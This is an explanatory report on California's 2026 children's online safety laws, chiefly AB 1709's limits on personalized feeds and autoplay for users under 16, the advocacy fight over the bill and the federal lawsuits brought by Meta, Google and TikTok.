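# California's 2026 children's online safety laws: industry response, court challenges and whether the laws will work

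## What the 13 laws require

California's 2026 children's online safety laws are 13 statutes that limit how companies may design social media, AI chatbots and certain toys for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 10 September 2026. The most contested, AB 1709, bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 features that the statute calls "addictive", mainly feeds that software selects for each user and videos that play automatically. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google (the owner of YouTube) and TikTok sued in federal court on 4 November 2026 to block it.

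Newsom defended the package by arguing that parents cannot protect children from these products on their own. "Can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms," he said at the signing, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). He also blamed Congress and the president for failing to act, The American Bazaar reported in *California Gov. Newsom signs 13 laws targeting social media, AI risks* (2026). Maria Raine attended the signing. One of the laws is named after her 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT.

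California already had laws on children's online safety. SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts personalized feeds for anyone under 18 unless a parent consents. These feeds, which the statutes call "addictive feeds", select or rank posts using what the platform knows about the user. The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), passed in 2025, will require devices and app stores to tell apps which age bracket a user falls into. AB 56, also from 2025, requires mental health warning labels for minors on social media. Both 2025 laws and SB 976's age-checking provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Large platforms will therefore have to meet several overlapping sets of duties from that day, and those in AB 1709 are the newest and strictest.

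### The package as signed

Neither Lecher's CalMatters report nor MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) lists the 13 laws by bill number. Press reports on the signing describe seven, which the table lists. Under the state constitution, a bill signed in September normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so each law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless its text sets another date.

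| Law | Core requirement |
| --- | --- |
| AB 1709 | No addictive features for users under 16 on covered platforms |
| AB 2 | Financial penalties, up to $1 million per child, for large social media companies whose negligence harms a child |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Time limits, crisis procedures and parental controls for minors who use AI chatbots |
| SB 867 | Four-year halt to making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 |
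| Age-checking law, probably AB 1856 | Wider and revised age-checking requirements |
| Law on child abuse content | Broader duties for companies to act on such content |
| Law on AI-generated and altered images | Existing protections against child sexual abuse material extended to synthetic and digitally altered images |

AB 1856 is an inferred match for the law CalMatters described. The bill had passed the Assembly by the summer and would extend age signals, the age-bracket information that devices pass to apps, to browsers and websites. The last two rows may describe one statute that two outlets summarized differently.

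Two bills often mentioned with the package are not part of it. They create standards for independent auditors of AI systems, and Newsom announced them separately. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that announcement several hours before MLex published its notice on the children's laws.

AB 2246 repeals and replaces the Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on the design of online services that children are likely to use. CalMatters mentioned AB 2246 next to the auditor bills but did not make clear whether it is one of the 13. The 2022 code was in litigation for most of its existence. The law firm summary in Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) explains that AB 2246 drops the requirement that companies write impact assessments of their products, which the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit,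 had found unconstitutional. Businesses must instead take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children. A child may void contract terms tied to a design feature, and companies may not make the collection of a child's data a condition of using the service.

The measure on synthetic abuse images has drawn the least public argument. The American Bazaar says it extends existing protections to AI-generated or digitally altered material that depicts a person under 18 engaged in sexual conduct. Sexual images of real children have no constitutional protection, because making them abuses a child. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors, reasoning that no child had been harmed in producing them. An altered photograph of an identifiable child is much more likely to be unprotected than an entirely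 AI-generated picture, unless the generated picture is legally obscene. Any challenge to the measure would probably rely on this distinction, though none of the companies suing over AB 1709 has an obvious interest in bringing one.

### How AB 1709 works

Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal introduced AB 1709, which is now Chapter 183 of the Statutes of 2026. CalMatters' bill page, *AB 1709* (2026), lists the bill's successive versions. The first stated only that the Legislature intended to set a minimum age for social media accounts. The next barred platforms from letting anyone under 16 create or keep an account. Late amendments replaced the ban on accounts with a ban on features, and Newsom signed the amended bill.

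**Which platforms it covers.** The statute applies to "covered platforms". In April, the legislative analysis in the California Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026) called the bill's definition of that term "virtually identical" to the one in SB 976, which covers websites and apps that provide a personalized feed as a significant part of their service. The SB 976 definition excludes sites where users interact only through purchases or reviews, and feeds whose main purpose is cloud storage. The test depends on how a product works, not on its size or whether its owner calls it social media. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube clearly meet it.

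The Attorney General, who heads the state's Department of Justice, may also change the scope of "covered platform" by regulation if necessary to reach services that offer addictive features to users under 16, so a company just outside the definition today could be covered later.

**What counts as an addictive feature.** The enacted text lists an addictive feed, autoplay, and any other feature that the Attorney General adds by regulation. It describes these as "psychologically exploitative" features, intended to maximize engagement, that foreseeably lead to compulsive use. A court will probably have to decide whether the state must prove that a listed feature fits this description. If not, every autoplaying video is covered. If so, a platform could argue that its autoplay was never meant to maximize engagement or does not lead to compulsive use, and each enforcement case would become a dispute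 between expert witnesses.

The final definition in AB 1709 does not name infinite scroll or notifications, although the April version named both. News reports usually describe AB 1709 as a law against infinite scroll and autoplay. It does cover infinite scroll when the feed is personalized, as it nearly always is on the large platforms. But an endless feed of posts in date order, all from accounts the user has chosen to follow, would seem to be lawful until the Attorney General writes a rule against it. The same applies to notifications sent in the middle of the night, at least under AB 1709.

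AB 1709's definition of an addictive feed begins with the same wording as SB 976's, so the exceptions in SB 976 are the best guide to what a 15-year-old's account may still contain. Those exceptions let a platform show posts from people and groups the user has subscribed to, as long as it does not rank the posts by other information about the user. The platform may return search results if it does not store the search terms and tie them to the user. It may also offer private messages and show the next item in an existing series from the same creator. A 15-year-old could therefore follow a football club, read its posts newest first, search for a chemistry lesson, play it and send it to a friend. The platform could not use the fact that she watched the lesson to choose what she sees next.

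A company that does not want to build such a product must instead keep under-16s off its platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that this makes the amended law effectively a ban.

AB 1709 is also stricter than SB 976 on parental consent. SB 976 lets a parent consent to a personalized feed for a child, but the official digest of AB 1709 describes no such option. A parent who is happy for a 14-year-old to use the ordinary version of YouTube apparently cannot authorize it.

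**How platforms will identify users under 16**

Besides the outright prohibition, AB 1709 requires platforms to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that they do not offer addictive features to users under 16. Platforms will rely mainly on the age signal under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act. From January 2027, an app developer must request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when someone downloads and launches the app. One bracket covers ages 13 to 15, so the signal separates users under 16 from older ones. An earlier version of AB 1709 expressly linked the two laws, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as requiring platforms to verify ages "pursuant to the Digital Age Assurance Act".

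How much more a platform must do is uncertain. A signal is accurate only if someone typed the correct birth date into the phone, and a company may hold other evidence that an account belongs to a child. Regulations or the first enforcement case will have to establish whether ignoring that evidence is "reasonable".

Only the Attorney General and local public prosecutors may sue under AB 1709; parents and children cannot. Early drafts left the penalty amount blank, but the final law reportedly sets maximum civil penalties of $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing one.

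Because the penalty applies per child, a small error rate on a very large platform can be expensive. Suppose a video app has one million users under 16 in California and correctly removes autoplay for 96% of them. The remaining 40,000 still get it because the app has misjudged their ages. At the negligent rate, the maximum penalty is 40,000 × $25,000, or $1 billion. If prosecutors could show that the company knew those users were under 16, the maximum would be $2 billion. A court could order far less, or nothing if it found the company's age checks reasonable, so the meaning of "reasonable" matters a great deal. No method of estimating age is right every time, which gives a cautious company a strong incentive to treat users as under 16 when it is unsure, including some who are adults.

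AB 1709 also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission, which sits within the state Department of Justice for administrative purposes but is otherwise independent. It must report to the Legislature and the Governor by 1 January each year. Earlier drafts of the bill required the Attorney General to consult the commission before writing regulations, and gave the commission the task of advising on enforcement. Under the final law, the commission advises state government on online safety in general, and the Attorney General may write regulations without consulting it.

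**The Legislature's reasons.** The statute opens with a long list of findings, which state that companies built their products to encourage compulsive use, that internal documents show the companies knew this, and that adolescents are especially vulnerable because their self-control is still developing. Lawmakers wrote these findings with court challenges in mind. One declares that California has a "compelling interest" in protecting minors from such products, a phrase from the strictest test courts apply to speech restrictions.

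The findings have weaknesses that the companies can use. Several describe heavy social media use as "associated with" or "linked to" distress and changes in the brain, which does not establish that the use caused the harm. Another still supports "a minimum age requirement for social media use", although the amended law restricts features and sets no minimum age for an account. That finding appears to be left over from the earlier draft, and anyone arguing that the amendments changed little could cite it.

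### The other main laws

AB 2 makes large social media companies liable for penalties of up to $1 million per child when their negligence injures children. It leaves design decisions to the companies, whereas AB 1709 specifies which features they must remove.

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold continuing, personal conversations. An operator must establish users' ages or apply the child protections by default. For minors, it must set time limits, restrict targeted advertising, keep long-term memory of past conversations off unless someone turns it on, and follow set procedures when a user threatens self-harm. The chatbot may not claim to be human or simulate romantic interest in a child.

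SB 867 suspends for four years the manufacture and sale of toys with built-in companion chatbots for children under 16. It is the only law in the table that takes a whole class of product off the market. The others regulate how products work or what companies owe when they fail.

### The legal ideas behind the court fight

In court, opponents of laws like these generally argue that the Constitution or a federal statute forbids them, and rarely that they are unwise. The same few ideas come up in nearly every case.

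The **First Amendment** to the US Constitution prevents the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so Instagram may delete a teenager's post for any reason it likes, but California needs a constitutionally adequate reason to make Instagram do so. Three groups can claim that a law such as AB 1709 burdens their speech. Platforms say that choosing and ordering posts is an editorial act, much like a newspaper's choice of front-page stories. Minors have their own speech rights, including a right to receive information, though the state may restrict their access to some material that adults are free to see, such as pornography. Adults are affected because a platform cannot identify users under 16 without checking everyone, and some adults will stop reading or posting rather than prove their age.

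California argues that a feature like autoplay is part of how a product works and doesn't express anything. If a court agrees that a law regulates only conduct, the First Amendment hardly restrains it, and the state needs only a rational reason for the law.

When a law burdens speech, judges choose between two main tests. Under **strict scrutiny**, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The law fails if a less restrictive measure, such as better parental controls, would serve that interest. Most laws fail this test. Under **intermediate scrutiny**, the state must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The state need not prove that it chose the least restrictive method, and it often wins.

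Which test a court applies usually depends on whether the law singles out speech for its content. A law that barred platforms from showing teenagers posts about dieting would target content and get strict scrutiny. One that bars autoplay for every video, whatever its subject, looks content-neutral and has a good chance of getting the milder test. Much of the argument over AB 1709 is therefore about whether it targets content. The companies look for anything in the text that makes coverage depend on the kind of speech a site carries, while the state stresses that the law bans the same features regardless of what the posts are about.

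A challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack. A **facial challenge** attacks the whole law. In speech cases, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, so the court must consider the full range of services and features the law might reach. An **as-applied challenge** attacks only a specific application of the law. For instance, Meta might argue that the state cannot constitutionally apply AB 1709 to the Instagram feed, and offer evidence about how that feed selects posts. Such a case is easier to win because the facts are specific, but winning leaves the law in force against everyone else.

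Because lawsuits take years and AB 1709 starts in January, companies ask for a **preliminary injunction**, which stops the state from enforcing a law while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether refusing the order would cause it harm that money cannot repair, how the hardships on each side compare, and where the public interest lies. In First Amendment cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the matter, because courts treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. Either side can appeal the injunction ruling immediately, and a judge who grants an injunction may still uphold the law after a trial.

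An injunction can also block only part of a law. Most of SB 976 is in force after a Ninth Circuit ruling in September 2025, but its requirement that platforms hide like and share counts from minors by default is blocked. An injunction also doesn't necessarily protect companies that stayed out of the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges should generally give relief only to the parties before them, so an order won by Meta, Google and TikTok might leave a smaller rival bound by AB 1709.

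**Section 230** of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for content that somebody else supplied. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but cannot treat Facebook as the publisher. Section 230 is harder to apply to children's safety laws because the same harm can be blamed on an app's design or on its content. A family suing under AB 2 may say that an app's design kept their daughter awake until four every morning. The company will reply that the design would not have kept her awake without videos to watch, so the complaint must be about the videos, which other people made. Whether the family's case goes ahead depends on which description the court accepts.

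**Preemption** is the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress sometimes writes the override into a statute. Section 230, for example, bars liability under any inconsistent state law, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which governs the collection of data from children under 13, forbids states to impose inconsistent liability for the same activities. Judges can also infer preemption, either because a company could not obey both laws or because Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left states no room. A bill that Congress has not passed does not preempt state law, and neither does a president's stated preference. A federal statute can still preempt a state law that survives every First Amendment objection.

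## What companies, trade groups and advocates said about the social media laws

In November, Meta, Google and TikTok took to court the First Amendment objections that opponents had raised with the Legislature in April. At that point AB 1709 would have banned accounts for under-16s, and trade associations, civil liberties groups and LGBTQ organizations opposed it. By the end of August lawmakers had amended it to ban features instead, and the opposition had split. EFF asked Newsom to veto the amended bill, arguing that it would still work as a ban. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group that had criticized the bill in June, congratulated the Legislature on regulating design instead of banning children.

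### Positions on the account ban

Three organizations sponsored AB 1709, according to *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 16 April hearing. They were Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's technology; the Organization for Social Media Safety; and the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls, a state agency. By the end of June, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the California Police Chiefs Association and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego also supported the bill. The institute wrote to two Senate committees on 17 June to change its position to support. The California Family Council, a conservative Christian group, backed the bill too, and LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026) lists 39 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors.

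The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* recommends an age limit of 16, and the researcher Ravi Iyer made the most developed case for closing accounts. They argued that a 13-year-old who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with the friends who stay, so each child remains on an app that all of them might be happier without. With an age limit for everyone, a child who leaves is no longer cut off from friends. Haidt and Iyer added that partial measures, such as restricted teen accounts, had proved less effective and did not solve this problem. Their argument is a poor fit for the law that Newsom signed, because an Instagram account with its personalized feed switched off is itself a restricted teen account, and a child's friends can all still be on the app.

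The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), the analysis for a hearing on 30 June, lists seven supporters and 25 opponents. Neither this list nor the April one includes Meta, Google, TikTok, Snap or the California Chamber of Commerce, but that does not make the companies neutral, since they can oppose a popular bill through a trade association without signing a letter themselves. Four trade associations wrote a joint letter against the bill: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress, and NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta. Net Influencer, a trade publication for the creator economy, also reported that Meta and Google were lobbying in Sacramento.

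The four associations argued that research had not shown that social media causes poor mental health among young people in general. They expected a court to strike the bill down, citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a California law on violent video games. Committee staff disagreed with the comparison because that law targeted violent content, while AB 1709 did not depend on content. The associations also predicted that teenagers would get around the ban with their parents' help, and that those who did leave would move to sites that invest less in safety. Such a move is less likely under the enacted law, because teenagers who can keep an account have less reason to leave. The prediction about evasion still applies, because the enacted law also depends on age checks.

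Both sides cited Australia, which closed social media accounts to under-16s in December 2025. Haidt and Iyer pointed to the 4.7 million accounts that platforms had deactivated within a month. Chamber of Progress pointed to regulators' reports in March that many under-16s had kept accounts or created new ones. Both claims can be true, and neither is much help in predicting what removing autoplay will do in California. Letters like these help show what a group wants and what compromise it might accept, but they are poor evidence of how a law will perform because each group chooses the figures that help its case.

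Civil liberties, youth and LGBTQ groups also opposed the account ban. In the Woodhull Foundation's *Coalition Opposition re. A.B. 1709* (2026), dated 9 April, a group of them called it "an extreme measure" out of proportion to the risks. The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, accepted that social media can contribute to bullying, anxiety and depression, and welcomed the proposed e-Safety Advisory Commission. But it warned that some LGBTQ teenagers have no support at home and find it only online. Committee staff had replied to similar concerns in April that under-16s could still view social media without an account, but conceded that isolated teenagers would lose "a community of friends".

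Many of these opponents wanted stricter rules for the platforms. Design It For Us, a youth-led coalition that campaigns for safer product design, was on the June list of opponents. Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, asked for a law aimed at specific features, including invasive push notifications and algorithms driven by users' behavior. The lists record positions on the account ban, so not all 25 organizations necessarily opposed the law that Newsom signed.

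The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky wrote in *The Sacramento Bee* on 10 June that the First Amendment prevented California from simply copying Australia. He also objected that age checks would shut out adults who were unable or unwilling to link their identification to their online activity. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Assembly Bill 1709 would violate the First Amendment* (2026) argued that the ban would undermine parental choice. The later amendments partly addressed Chemerinsky's first objection, but they did little about age checks for adults and nothing for parents who want to approve a personalized feed.

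### How the ban on accounts became a ban on features

Supporters of the April bill described it as milder than its text. *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, a question-and-answer sheet from Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's office, said that companies could change their interfaces and keep their young users. The Assembly Judiciary Committee likewise assumed that a platform could offer youth accounts without a personalized feed. EPIC could find no provision that allowed this. The bill excluded under-16s from any platform where a personalized feed was a significant part of the service. Instagram would therefore have had to refuse a 15-year-old even an account without a personalized feed, unless it removed the feed for adults too.

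In *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a letter to the Senate privacy committee on 18 June, EPIC offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. EPIC had filed briefs defending SB 976 and the Age-Appropriate Design Code, and it feared that a poorly drafted law would damage better ones. If judges struck down the bill's account ban in broad language, the industry could quote that language against SB 976. EPIC also thought a ban would demand too little of the companies. A platform could close children's accounts without changing its design, and any child who evaded the ban would get the same feeds as before. EPIC proposed prohibiting the design features directly.

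By the hearing on 30 June, Lowenthal had agreed to do so. The committee's staff attributed his amendments to "good faith stakeholder concerns" and did not say whose. EPIC (2026) says it and youth online safety advocates worked with lawmakers on the changes. Its account is plausible because it had proposed the same solution 12 days before the hearing, though it has an interest in taking credit.

Common Sense Media took longer to change its public description of the bill. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* (2026), issued in May, chief executive Jim Steyer said the bill "goes after the design, not the speech", a phrase that suited the amended bill better than the original. He repeated the phrase in the *Statement on California Senate Judiciary Passage of AB 1709* (2026) on 1 July, when the organization still described the bill as a bar on accounts.

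The bill changed again between the June hearing and the final votes. The June amendments confined it to social media platforms and any other services the Attorney General added by regulation. The enacted text covers any website or app on which an addictive feature is a significant part of the service, and gives social media only as an example. Autoplay, which the statute does not define, counts as an addictive feature by itself. A streaming service such as Netflix that starts the next episode automatically could therefore be covered, although nobody in the public debate seems to have considered this.

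The version of AB 1709 before the June hearing would have let platforms use age-check data only to determine eligibility, required them to delete it quickly and barred them from using it for advertising. The enacted version has none of these limits. Common Sense Media had cited them as one reason it supported the bill. Their absence strengthens EFF's privacy objection, although other privacy laws may restrict the same data.

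| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result | What the bill barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Assembly privacy committee | 13–1 | Accounts |
| April | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–0 | Accounts |
| By late May | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 | Accounts |
| 28 May | Assembly floor | 76–0 | Accounts |
| June | Senate privacy committee | 7–0 | Accounts |
| 31 August | Senate floor | 39–0 | Features |
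| 31 August | Assembly floor, agreeing to Senate changes | 78–0 | Features |

The Assembly approved two rather different bills within about three months, with no floor votes against either. Members clearly wanted to pass something on children and social media, but it is unclear from the votes which design they preferred. Republicans who supported the final bill gave reasons that would have applied to either version. Josh Hoover, a joint author, said lawmakers should not leave the problem to the courts, and Carl DeMaio blamed Congress for failing to act.

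### Whether the amended law is still a ban

On 31 August, EFF told Newsom in *A.B. 1709* (2026) that the bill would "function as a ban on social media use" for under-16s. The next day, EPIC's Megan Iorio said that prohibiting the features "does not infringe on kids' rights to access digital spaces". Lowenthal agreed, saying that his bill governs how platforms are designed for children and does not affect their access.

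AB 1709 allows a platform to let someone under 16 create or keep an account if the account has no addictive features, so its wording doesn't ban under-16s from social media. But a platform that doesn't offer such accounts must delete its under-16 users' accounts and the personal information associated with them. Platforms aren't required to offer accounts without addictive features, so Meta, for example, can decide whether 15-year-olds in California keep their Instagram accounts.

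In June, EPIC warned that an account ban invites "malicious compliance", in which companies remove children instead of redesigning their products, and said this was happening in Florida. The enacted California law still leaves companies that option. Florida is an imperfect guide because its law restricts accounts on platforms that have addictive features, so a company gains little there by turning the features off only for children. In California, doing so would let a company keep its younger users. If the large platforms decide that a separate version is not worth the cost and the risk of penalties, EFF will have been right about the law's effect, even though EPIC has read the text correctly.

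EFF also argues that an account without these features would be hardly worth having. While the bill was still in the Senate, EFF wrote that the definition of an addictive feed covers basic inputs such as whom a user follows, which posts she likes and what interests she states. The statute treats the three differently:

- Posts from accounts she follows fall under the exception for subscriptions, though their videos may not play by themselves.
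- A feed chosen from her past likes is unlawful, because it relies on her earlier interactions with other people's posts.
- Stated interests could fall on either side. If she ticks "chess" when she signs up and the platform keeps using that choice to select posts, the feed is probably unlawful. If she types "chess" into a search box instead, the exception for searches applies.

In its veto request, EFF dropped the example about following and claimed more generally that the definition covers virtually every system platforms use to recommend posts. That is still too broad, because the definition does not cover a list of the day's most-watched videos if everyone gets the same list, which uses no information about the viewer. EFF has a better point about discovery. Teenagers often find a community when platforms show them people they did not know to look for, and the law removes the main tool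 that does this. With a feature-free account, the isolated LGBTQ teenagers whom the Trevor Project described would keep their existing friends and private messages but have more trouble finding new contacts. The enacted law makes "safe access to online community for isolated LGBTQ+ youth" a subject for the advisory commission's nonbinding advice, and requires at least one member with experience of LGBTQ civil rights or youth policy.

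EFF says the law would also weaken young people's ability to speak. The text is less restrictive than EFF suggests, because AB 1709 limits the feeds that under-16s receive but not where their posts go. A platform could still recommend a 15-year-old's song to adults who like similar music. But it could not recommend the song to other 15-year-olds based on their listening habits, and they may be the audience she wants.

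On age checks, EFF expects platforms to demand government identification or face scans. LAist's *CA legislature passes bill on addictive social media for younger kids* (2026) reports Lowenthal's reply that the device will supply the user's age and most users won't have to show an identity document. The statute partly supports him, because a platform must rely on the device's age signal first. If the signal fails, the platform must use the method set under SB 976, for which the Attorney General's regulations are due by 1 January 2027. EFF is right that adults must go through the process too, but wrong that platforms are liable every time a child gets past a check. The state must show at least negligence, and a court must consider the platform's good-faith efforts to comply.

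EFF's complaint that AB 1709 conflicts with SB 976 also seems overstated. The two laws differ on parental consent, but a company can comply with both by ignoring that consent until a child turns 16, which may annoy parents.

Under either group's reading, it is unclear whether the law covers people who watch without logging in. EPIC complained in June that an account ban would not stop platforms from tracking these visitors' devices to serve them autoplay and personalized feeds. AB 1709 now bars those features for any "user" under 16, but it defines a user as a Californian who "accesses or seeks to create an account on a covered platform". A court could read this to include everyone who opens the site, or only people with accounts. Under the second reading, a child could get autoplay back by logging out of YouTube.

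How the law is presented may matter too. EPIC advised against "a law that looks like a ban and is marketed like a ban", because judges in the Ninth Circuit would probably treat it as one. Lawmakers took most of this advice, but the law keeps other traces of the old bill besides the finding on a minimum age. The new chapter is titled "Covered Platform Age Restriction", and the part on the commission defines 16 as the "minimum age". Lecher's CalMatters headline describes California as "banning teens from 'addictive' social media", and MyNewsLA's *Newsom Signs Legislation Banning Addictive Social Media* (2026) uses similar language. The companies' lawyers can cite the statute's wording along with the finding, although none of this changes what a platform must do and judges begin with the operative text.

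### Reactions to the signing

Newsom and the legislators who wrote the bills compared the laws with ordinary product safety rules. At the signing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that the state expects cribs and car seats to be safe but had never asked the same of technology. Lowenthal had earlier compared AB 1709 to the rule that children wear helmets on bicycles and skateboards. These comparisons fit the state's argument in court that it is regulating products, not speech. But the helmet analogy is imperfect, because AB 1709 changes what teenagers come across online, while a helmet doesn't limit where a cyclist can ride.

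Common Sense Media called the signing a "major victory for kids", and Steyer urged legislators in every other state to introduce the same bill. By then the organization had endorsed both the account ban and its replacement, which suggests it cared more about getting a strong law passed first in California than about which mechanism the law used.

Weeks before the signing, Meta had agreed to settle child safety claims by California and 28 other states. In ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), its spokesperson Jim Cullinan responded to the signing by defending personalization, saying that "a tailored experience" is an important part of what makes Facebook and Instagram valuable to teenagers. Many teenagers would probably agree, but the law's supporters also worry about how much a feed appeals to them.

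Cullinan also said that personalization is how Meta delivers age-appropriate content. The statute allows much of this. A platform may select posts using a device signal that the user is a minor, so Instagram could apply one filter against violent or sexual material to every account with such a signal. But it would lose the ability to tailor the feed to each minor. Suppose a 14-year-old keeps stopping at posts about extreme dieting. Showing her fewer of them because of that behavior is personalization, just as showing her more would be, and the statute has no clear exception for personalization that protects the user. Meta's objection has some force here, although a feed that ignored her behavior also wouldn't show her more dieting posts in response to it.

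The trade associations' arguments have changed little from bill to bill. NetChoice (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 976, arguing that its members already offered parental tools and that the bill violated the First Amendment, but he signed it. In June 2026, CCIA (2026) testified on the law's regulations, asking for clear, objective definitions and warning that age checks encourage people to hand over identity documents or biometric data. AB 1709 relies on the same regulations when a device sends no age signal, so any changes CCIA wins will affect both laws.

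AB 2 has a similar history. Lowenthal proposed higher penalties for social media companies in 2024 in AB 3172. In *California AB 3172 Letter of Opposition*, NetChoice's general counsel, Szabo (2024), said the bill's penalties were so extreme and its duties so vague that even the most conscientious platform would struggle to comply. Amendments then limited enforcement to public prosecutors and required proof that a company had acted knowingly and willfully, but the bill still died on the Senate floor. Two years later, Lowenthal won passage of AB 2, which requires proof only of negligence. OpenAI, however, supported SB 1119, the chatbot law in the 2026 package.

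## The lawsuits by Meta, Google and TikTok against AB 1709

In June, about four months before the companies sued, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff anticipated the lawsuits' main argument, that a platform's way of presenting posts is itself protected speech. AB 1709's opponents had not yet made this claim, but staff discussed it because platforms had used it against other laws. They thought its strength would vary by platform. Quoting the Ninth Circuit, they wrote that a feed that carries out human editorial decisions is more likely to count as expression, while an algorithm that "responds solely to how users act online" probably does not. They doubted that enough features were human-curated to invalidate the whole law. All three suits ask only for relief covering the company's own services, which may mean the companies' lawyers had the same doubt.

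Staff were fairly confident that the law could withstand the other objections. They expected a court to find it content-neutral, apply intermediate scrutiny and probably uphold it, because under-16s could still use the same platforms with the features turned off. They also thought Section 230 did not bar a law about a platform's own design. They were more worried about age checks. The Supreme Court allowed states to require proof of age on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but staff could not say whether judges would be as lenient about age checks for ordinary speech. Their analysis is the fullest official legal argument for AB 1709, but they wrote it for legislators about to vote on the bill, and the enacted text covers more services than the amendments they examined.

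### Three suits in three cities

Meta, Google and TikTok each sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 4 November 2026. The table draws on *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (The Dispute Index, 2026), which compares the three complaints, and *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026), a longer article on Meta's.

| | Meta | Google | TikTok |
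| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiffs | Meta Platforms | Google and YouTube | TikTok Inc. and TikTok USDS Joint Venture |
| Court | Northern District, San Francisco | Northern District, San Jose | Central District, Los Angeles |
| Case number | 3:26-cv-13201 | 5:26-cv-13204 | 2:26-cv-12965 |
| Length of complaint | 49 pages | 28 pages | 60 pages |
| Services | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | YouTube | TikTok |
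| First Amendment claims | Feed ban and autoplay ban | Feed ban | Limits on curating content |
| Section 230 claims | Feed ban, autoplay ban and account deletion | Feed ban and autoplay ban | Challenged provisions |
| Main emphasis | Editorial discretion | Parental choice | Having to redesign the service for younger users |

A complaint contains allegations and legal arguments that the plaintiff's lawyers have chosen to help their client win. Before granting an injunction, a judge will usually want sworn statements, for example from the engineers who run a feed, and the state can contest those statements.

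The companies are suing separately because the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that their trade association, NetChoice, could not challenge SB 976's personalized-feed rules on its members' behalf. The court said the claim depends on how each company's feed works. NetChoice had sued in 2024, when its members included Amazon, Google, Lyft and Meta, as Courthouse News reported. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits on 13 November 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025). In those complaints, TikTok pointed out that no court had decided whether the feed rules were unconstitutional for any particular platform, and Meta said it was suing to get an answer, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reported.

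The AB 1709 suits repeat this approach a year later. If Meta proves that its ranking software expresses the company's editorial judgment, other companies such as Snap and Pinterest will have a useful precedent, but each will still have to sue and describe its own software.

### Whether a feed is editorial work

Meta argues that AB 1709 would "appoint the State as the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban*, 2026). Meta relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some feeds of other people's posts as the product of a platform's editorial choices. Meta reasons that selecting and ordering posts is a kind of speech. AB 1709 bars Meta from selecting posts the way it prefers for readers under 16 and leaves it with an order the state accepts, such as newest first. On that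 reasoning, the state must justify the law under one of the First Amendment tests.

The argument depends heavily on what the software does. When Instagram moves a bullying post down everyone's feed, it applies a rule that people at Meta wrote because they disapprove of bullying. When it shows a 14-year-old a fourth basketball clip because she watched the first three to the end, nobody at Meta is expressing a view about basketball. Real feeds do both. Software predicts what a user will watch, and staff decide which posts it can show and which it should favor. Meta will want to emphasize the decisions its staff make, while California will want to focus on the software's predictions.

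The wording of AB 1709 helps California here, because it leaves most of Meta's content rules alone and mainly restricts the use of what Meta knows about an individual child. Meta can reply that choosing content to suit a particular reader is still an editor's job. TikTok made this argument by analogy in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026), saying that bookstores, TV networks and streaming services all curate content according to users' preferences.

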